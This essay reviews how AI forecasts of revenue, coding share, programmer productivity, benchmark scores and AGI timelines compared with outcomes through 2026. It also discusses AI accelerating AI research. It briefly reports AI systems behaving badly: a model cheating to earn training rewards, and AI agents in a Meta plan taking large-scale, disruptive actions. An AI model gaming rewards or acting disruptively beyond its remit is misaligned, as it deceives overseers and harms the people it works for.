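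The companies' own expectations were low too. Anthropic's "base case" was $2 billion of revenue in 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its annualized revenue had passed $4 billion by that summer and was $9 billion at the end of the year.

Other companies' past growth was also a poor guide to OpenAI's. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for other large American companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year. Besides Nvidia, it found only a drugmaker with a new hepatitis treatment and a gas exporter during a price spike, and growth at both soon stalled. It concluded that OpenAI would probably miss its own revenue projections, which run to 2028. OpenAI may still miss them, but its annualized revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion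 to over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast much faster growth in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024. He admitted that extending this pace was naive, but on that basis he expected a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026.

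Whether he was right depends on which companies' revenue is counted. Microsoft's AI revenue exceeded $9.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $37 billion a year, according to The Information's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*. Anthropic's revenue was $65 billion at the end of July, and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. In late July, Axios (2026) had put the combined figure at about $120 billion.

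| Whose revenue | Annualized, 2026 | Compared with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January to March | $37 billion | 63% too low |
| Anthropic, end of July | $65 billion | 35% too low |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July or August | $105 to $120 billion | Reached |

Aschenbrenner wrote about a single established giant, so the strict reading of his forecast is the fair one, and on that reading it was too high. Nusca (2025) reported in *Microsoft's AI business has topped an annual revenue run rate* that Microsoft's AI revenue was already running at $13 billion a year in January 2025. Doubling every six months would have taken it past $50 billion by January 2026. But the forecast was very good for anyone who cared mainly about how much money the leading AI developers would make. In March 2026 it had seemed a clear failure even by the most generous count, which was about $60 billion.

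The companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger. Microsoft's total includes revenue from renting servers to OpenAI, so adding it to OpenAI's revenue would count some money twice.

Revenue can't keep growing at this pace for long. You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would match the world economy in about six years. They think the timing of the slowdown depends on where the growth comes from. If customers are still catching up with what existing models can do, growth will slow once most of them have caught up, but each better model may start a new round of adoption. Growth may already have begun to slow in 2026. The companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and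 then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this literally.

### Public attention

AI Digest's participants overestimated public concern about advancing technology. The question used a regular poll in which Americans name the country's most important problem. In 2024, about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few participants had forecast more than 5%, some because they expected AI to take enough jobs to alarm people.

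Epoch AI suspects that most participants picked a small round number, so the error may not reveal much about how they think. The poll is also a strict test of concern, because respondents name only the most important problem, and someone very worried about AI can still name the cost of living. But the participants knew the wording and the starting figure, and they still expected a rise of about 1.6 points when the actual rise was about 0.2. People who follow AI closely enough to take a long survey about it probably overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

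### Code written by AI

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

Amodei was wrong if he meant all the world's code. Even Google, which makes its own AI models, said AI wrote only about half of its code around the end of 2025. It is less clear whether he was right if he meant Anthropic's code. In October he said that the forecast had come true for many of the company's teams. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded that it was probably false for the company as a whole, at least for code that ended up in its products and main systems.

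Much of this dispute is about what to count. AI writes many short scripts that people run once and throw away, and including them raises its share. It is also unclear how to count a suggested line that a programmer accepts and then half rewrites. Nobody had settled these questions in March 2025, so Amodei's forecast had a date and a number but no resolution criteria. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. For them, the forecast date was probably too early by about a year or less.

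Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would have been little help in predicting programmers' output. If AI writes 90% of the lines but checking them takes as long as writing them used to, the programmer doesn't finish any sooner.

### Whether programmers work faster

METR, the group that measures AI's time horizon, tested this in a randomized trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The economists and machine learning experts METR asked expected cuts of nearly 40%.

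The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 instead of the 76 they had expected. Even after finishing, they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. Although the trial can't show that AI slowed programmers in general, it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, even on work they have just done.

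METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the effect had probably reversed. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This reluctance made the results unreliable, and it is good evidence that programmers use AI but not that they produce more with it.

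Programmers' own estimates have risen much faster. In one survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding about 1.25 times as fast. In another, seven months later in April 2026, they estimated about four times. Given the results of METR's first trial, neither figure should be taken literally, but the rise between them is harder to dismiss because a constant tendency to exaggerate would not produce it.

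Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean more software. In 2026 the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article about their work. Downloads did not rise to match either. A simple formula shows how such a large gain can shrink. If AI speeds up only part of a job, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up of that part)

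Here "share" is the fraction of the original time that the faster part took. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, and the other work took as long as before, releases would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), or about 1.3. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. The real figures may have other causes, such as programmers putting more into each release or starting projects they never finish. But if deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take most of the time, software firms are in much the same position as factory owners who bought electric motors but kept the shafts.

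### How well Amara's law fits

The five forecasts here that can be compared with an outcome were all made two years or less in advance, so they test only the first half of the law.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI revenue of one big company, mid-2026 | $100 billion | $65 billion at most | Too high |
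| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Code written by AI, September 2025 | 90% | About half at Google a few months later | Too high |
| Effect of AI on programmers' time, 2025 | 24% less | 19% more | Too high |

Four of the five were too high, as the law predicts. This is weak support for the law, because Amodei's forecast and METR's trial became well known for how far off the expectations were. The two revenue forecasts also erred in opposite directions. Aschenbrenner extended a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year, while AI Digest's median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's starting figure. Combined revenue then grew faster than either had assumed. The law doesn't help in choosing between the two forecasts, and using it to cut the survey's $16 billion forecast would have made that forecast less accurate.

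The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a different rule, that models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think human-level AI is close, but more useful at the rate expected by people who think it is far away. Epoch AI quotes him and thinks the survey largely supports this, except possibly on revenue. The exception may be smaller than it looks, because revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. A firm can buy AI for all its programmers in a day and then spend years learning how to release more software with it.

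Electric motors went through a similar stage between 1899 and 1919, when their share of American factory power rose from less than 5% to more than half but productivity hardly grew. A forecaster in 1899 could have underestimated how widely factories would adopt motors and overestimated how much motors would raise productivity. Under Amara's law, people also underestimate a technology's long-run effects, but it is too early to check this for today's AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even five years, the shortest period Licklider counted as the long run, won't have passed until late 2027.

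## What past errors justify expecting about the pace of AI

People draw opposite lessons from these records. Some look at the test scores and the famous theorems and conclude that AI will advance faster than forecasters expect. Others remember Simon, Minsky and the driverless taxis, and conclude that it will advance more slowly. Both groups want to adjust current forecasts for past errors, which works only if forecasters are likely to repeat those errors.

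### The argument for moving forecasts earlier

The argument for expecting faster progress goes roughly like this:

1. Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low.
2. The causes of those errors persist.
3. The questions that people have graded resemble the ones that matter.
4. So people should move their current forecasts earlier.

Typical forecasts have been too low. Crowds and superforecasters underestimated scores on MATH, LEAP's experts underestimated time horizons, and hardly anyone expected a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Even forecasts based on a trend could be too late. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk on the website of an MIT research center, extended METR's seven-month doubling trend and predicted that models would do a full day's work with 50% success in early 2027, but they did so by March 2026.

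Some forecasters were about right, and some expected too much. AI Digest's participants came close on most benchmarks for 2025, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. People who extended the trend in AI forecasting ability had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thinks this has happened on schedule. No single correction suits all of these forecasters. On the evidence available in August 2026, moving the dates in *AI 2027* earlier, on the grounds that forecasters are always too cautious, would have made them less accurate.

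Whether forecasters will repeat past errors depends on what caused them. Some kept using an old rate of progress after the rate had changed, which is easy to fix. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Moving their forecasts earlier again because people underestimate AI would partly correct the same mistake twice. LEAP's panel, whose forecasts were still far too low that spring, seems to need the correction more.

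Even people who follow AI closely can be surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledges that its author had expected the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around twenty times as long.

That result is also evidence about whether the graded questions resemble the important ones. The same post estimates that the horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks. The horizon therefore varies by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of task, even within software. If horizons on both kinds of task doubled every 3.6 months, the harder kind would be about a year and a half to two years behind. The delay could be much longer for work that nobody has measured this way.

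Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives other reasons not to equate benchmark performance with the ability to do a job. Someone who already knows the code might finish some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time needed by the newcomers METR uses for comparison. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, when tasks are long enough that models succeed half the time, models always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. A company can retry the tasks that sometimes work, but it still needs people for the ones that never do.

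AI research is the job that matters most here, because automating it could speed up everything else. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want new concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want models that perform better and cost less to train. These companies have made fifteen years of progress without much new theory.

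In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who says that most of the work is finding a measure that models can't game. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He adds that improvements found on one narrow measure tend to help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate better, and it turned out to be useful for almost everything. Patel's answer is good for the first stage of training but weaker for later stages, which reward models for completing tasks, because a model can earn the reward by cheating.

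People can also forecast progress on a measure well but miss its consequences. The forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* reports that its author followed AI progress closely but didn't foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm the public and make regulation easier.

Past errors are a fairly strong reason to expect faster progress than a typical expert forecasts for a well-defined score a year or two ahead. They are a much weaker reason to revise a forecast of when AI will do a whole job, and a forecast that already uses the faster rate shouldn't be adjusted for them again.

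### The argument for moving forecasts later

The opposing argument starts from a longer history:

1. People have predicted human-level AI too early since the 1950s.
2. They mistook a working program for most of the job, and people still do.
3. Forecasts of human-level AI within a few years are the same kind of prediction.
4. So people should move those forecasts later.

Some past forecasts about AI were too optimistic, but the record of these errors partly reflects which forecasters got quoted. Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey were far more cautious. If a similar group were equally cautious today, that would not show that today's bold forecasters are wrong.

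There is a way to turn the long wait into a number. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of something that has failed to happen in n years, if one knows nothing else about it:

chance that it happens within k more years = k ÷ (n + k + 1)

If all one knows is that 70 years have passed without human-level AI, the chance that it arrives in the next three is 3 ÷ 74, or about 4%. But the formula ignores everything else we know, so it treats human-level AI as equally likely to arrive in 1970, when a robot took hours to find a few blocks, and in 2026. Estimates based on past rates also failed for the Millennium problems, because a new kind of solver had arrived. A long wait doesn't rule out a technology arriving soon. By 1996, people had been predicting a computer chess champion for almost forty years, and a computer beat Kasparov the next year.

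The claim that people still mistake a working program for most of the job holds up better. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report on Meta's abandoned plan to replace workers with AI agents. The plan included cutting some teams by 60%, and the agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". A reader who uses AI at work every day similarly complained to Patel of seeing nothing like what he describes. Patel largely agreed and said AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His forecast depends on AI becoming very good at AI research first.

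Today's forecasters have better evidence than Simon had. He generalised from a handful of programs and had no series of measurements to check his ten-year forecasts against. People who forecast automated AI research by 2028 can cite several years of measurements, and they will know within two years whether they were wrong. Simon's failure is therefore only weak evidence against their forecasts.

The history of premature predictions is a good reason to add years to a claim that AI will replace radiologists or drivers by a given date, but not to doubt that next year's models will score higher on benchmarks. Neither argument settles when AI will automate AI research, because nobody has checked how accurate forecasts of that have been.

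### How people have revised

Several forecasters have stated their views at least twice since the start of 2025, some of them precisely enough to compare.

| Forecaster | Subject | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI's impact by 2040, out of 10 | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (about January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
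| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Most of a decade away, at least (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |

LEAP's scale comes from the writer Nate Silver and works a little like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at 8 (a technology of the century), and agriculture is at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' most common choice had moved from 7 to 8. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

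In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median date for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, the probability is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

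The same experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and it probably did so in 2026. Their dates for AGI presumably depend partly on how fast they think AI is improving at software tasks, so it seems right to move those dates somewhat earlier. But the error doesn't justify dividing the wait for AGI by the same factor, because the time horizon covers software and the definition of AGI covers nearly all office work.

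The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025, as its staff saw progress fall behind *AI 2027*, then moved them earlier in April 2026. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder," the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from Kokotajlo's judgment, after trying a new model, that an automated coder needs a time horizon of one year rather than three. If time horizons double every four months, that lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

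Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hardly changed their forecasts in August, but in November they moved them sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

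Patel's change was larger. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Mathematics was a major reason. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to discover anything, and by the autumn of 2026 they were doing this constantly. He also cites company figures, including Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

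Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He was a guest on a 2025 podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, so his estimate may have moved about fifteen years earlier, although the title is weak evidence of his median at the time. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of computer chips, and Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak.

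In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. Erdil also made predictions that people can check much sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

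### Whether repeated moves show a mistake

A consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to move earlier, but it may still do so several times in a row. The AI Futures Project's last three updates all moved its estimate earlier, though the August one did so only slightly. If each update were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in eight, so the run is hardly suspicious. It also followed a year in which the estimate moved later.

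Forecasts also don't have to move equally often in both directions. A slow drift towards later dates during 2025, while no breakthrough came, followed by sudden jumps to earlier dates during 2026, is about what one would expect from someone reasoning well.

A large surprise is better evidence of a mistake than a small one. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They concluded that the model was wrong rather than that they had been unlucky. They have looked for the reason but haven't settled on one.

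A change in mood about AI can also be a mistake. Wiblin admits that he set out to explain why people had started to expect AGI later, and finished just as they changed their minds again. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. The new agents were a real advance, but the pessimism that autumn had little basis. Many people treated GPT-5 as a flop even though its scores were exactly on trend. Anyone who pushed back their AGI forecast because of GPT-5 made a mistake, and part of the return to earlier dates only corrected it.

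Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and think this agreement strengthens the evidence. On some Metaculus questions, the expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five. But the forecasters see the same new AI models and read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently.

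One could test for a mistake by asking LEAP's panelists what they expect their own median date for AGI to be a year from now. If they expect it to move earlier or later, that would show a mistake in their current date. A move that nobody expected would probably reflect new evidence.

### Correcting a three-year forecast

Suppose the people who answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 now forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index three years ahead. They expect it to gain 42 points, from 174 in November 2026 to 216 in November 2029. Their record on the five benchmarks for 2025, using the starting scores after o3, is:

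| Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.3 | 9.2 | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 27 | 47 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 16 | 16.7 | 1.04 |

Multiplying the expected gain by the typical ratio shifts the forecast. The geometric mean is the right average for this ratio because twice as fast and half as fast cancel out. It is 1.08, so the corrected gain is 42 × 1.08, or about 45 points, and the central forecast rises from 216 to 219.

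To widen it, measure how much the ratios vary. Their logarithms have a standard deviation s of 0.42. The average ratio is itself uncertain, because it comes from only n = 5 results, so the total is a little larger:

spread = s × √(1 + 1/n) = 0.42 × √1.2 ≈ 0.46

An error of that size is a factor of about 1.58 (e^0.46). Dividing and multiplying the gain of 45 points by this factor gives a range of roughly 29 to 72 points. The corrected forecast is therefore 219, with about a two-in-three chance that the index will be between 203 and 246. The index would reach 216 sometime between August 2028 and spring 2031.

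The shift is tiny and the range is huge. With only five results, a true ratio of 1.0 is entirely plausible, so this record gives little reason to move the forecast earlier but good reason to be much less sure of it. Someone who remembers only that forecasters underestimate AI would probably move the date earlier and stay just as confident.

This calculation assumes that three-year forecasts are off by the same factor as one-year forecasts. If each year's error were independent, fast and slow years would partly cancel and the range would shrink to about 207 to 236. But that range would be too narrow if the forecaster had the wrong rate.

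The forecast depends more on which past results are included than on how it is calculated. Adding the 2022 results for MATH and MMLU would raise the typical ratio from 1.08 to about 1.5 and the central forecast to 238, almost entirely because of the jump on MATH. Hypermind's participants made those forecasts, so they don't belong in AI Digest's record. But excluding every awkward result, even for good reasons, can make ranges too narrow.

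### When AI speeds up AI research

All the errors in that record come from a time when people did most of the research. If AI now does enough research to change the pace of progress, those errors are a poor guide to future ones. If the index rose at twice its present rate, it would gain 84 points in three years and reach 258, well above the top of the corrected range.

Cotra works out how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress. Capability grows because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods:

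total growth = growth from computing + growth from better methods

AI research assistants don't make computing power grow faster, at least at first, so the whole speedup has to come from better methods. If computing power and methods used to contribute equally to progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because METR's estimates are uncertain.

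Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doubling their labour doesn't double their discoveries. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, discoveries grow with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas run out sooner at that pace, which raises the requirement, perhaps to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close, though programmers have in the past badly misjudged how much AI helps them.

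If the acceleration compounds, even a recent record of forecasting errors goes out of date quickly. For example, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its forecasts partly against its finding that progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. By that measure, slowing the scenario by a quarter would have made it less accurate.

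However, the evidence for a doubling is far from solid. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published report had several plausible interpretations.

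A forecaster can allow for a feedback loop by giving it a separate probability. In the corrected forecast, the index has about a one-in-six chance of passing 246 by November 2029. If an intelligence explosion would certainly take it past that level, Erdil's 20% chance of one raises the total to about one in three (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6). A 50% chance, a little below Kokotajlo's, raises it to nearly 60%. Both totals depend mostly on a judgment about whether the loop will work, which no graded forecast has tested, and very little on the record of past errors.

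Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners choose in advance which observations would make them abandon the slower scenarios. One of their examples is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% may not measure quite the same thing, but it is close enough that planners should choose the threshold soon.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become much better at forecasting. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. A score below zero means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

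| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Individual people still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Using more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

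The Forecasting Research Institute reported similar results from its separate test, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). This comparison is less direct, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024 and the institute has to adjust for the different questions. In October 2025, the institute had extrapolated the trend and predicted parity in November 2026, which was only about four months too late.

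de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, partly because they can solve open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gives him an interest in the conclusion, but the Metaculus scores support him.

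AI forecasting systems will probably improve forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. They are cheap enough to answer thousands of questions and revise the answers every day, which no human panel can do. But their good record is on questions that resolve within months, so they don't yet solve the problem of forecasting AI several years ahead. Claude's estimate of a 0.05% chance for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model can underestimate AI progress as much as people do.

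Researchers can't easily fill the gap in the record of long-range forecasts by asking a model to forecast the past, because its training data already includes what happened. Telling the model to ignore that information works badly. A model trained only on text from before 2020 could make forecasts for 2025 without having seen the outcomes, and researchers could grade thousands of them. But those forecasts would still cover years when people did most of the research, so their accuracy may not carry over to years when AI does more of it.
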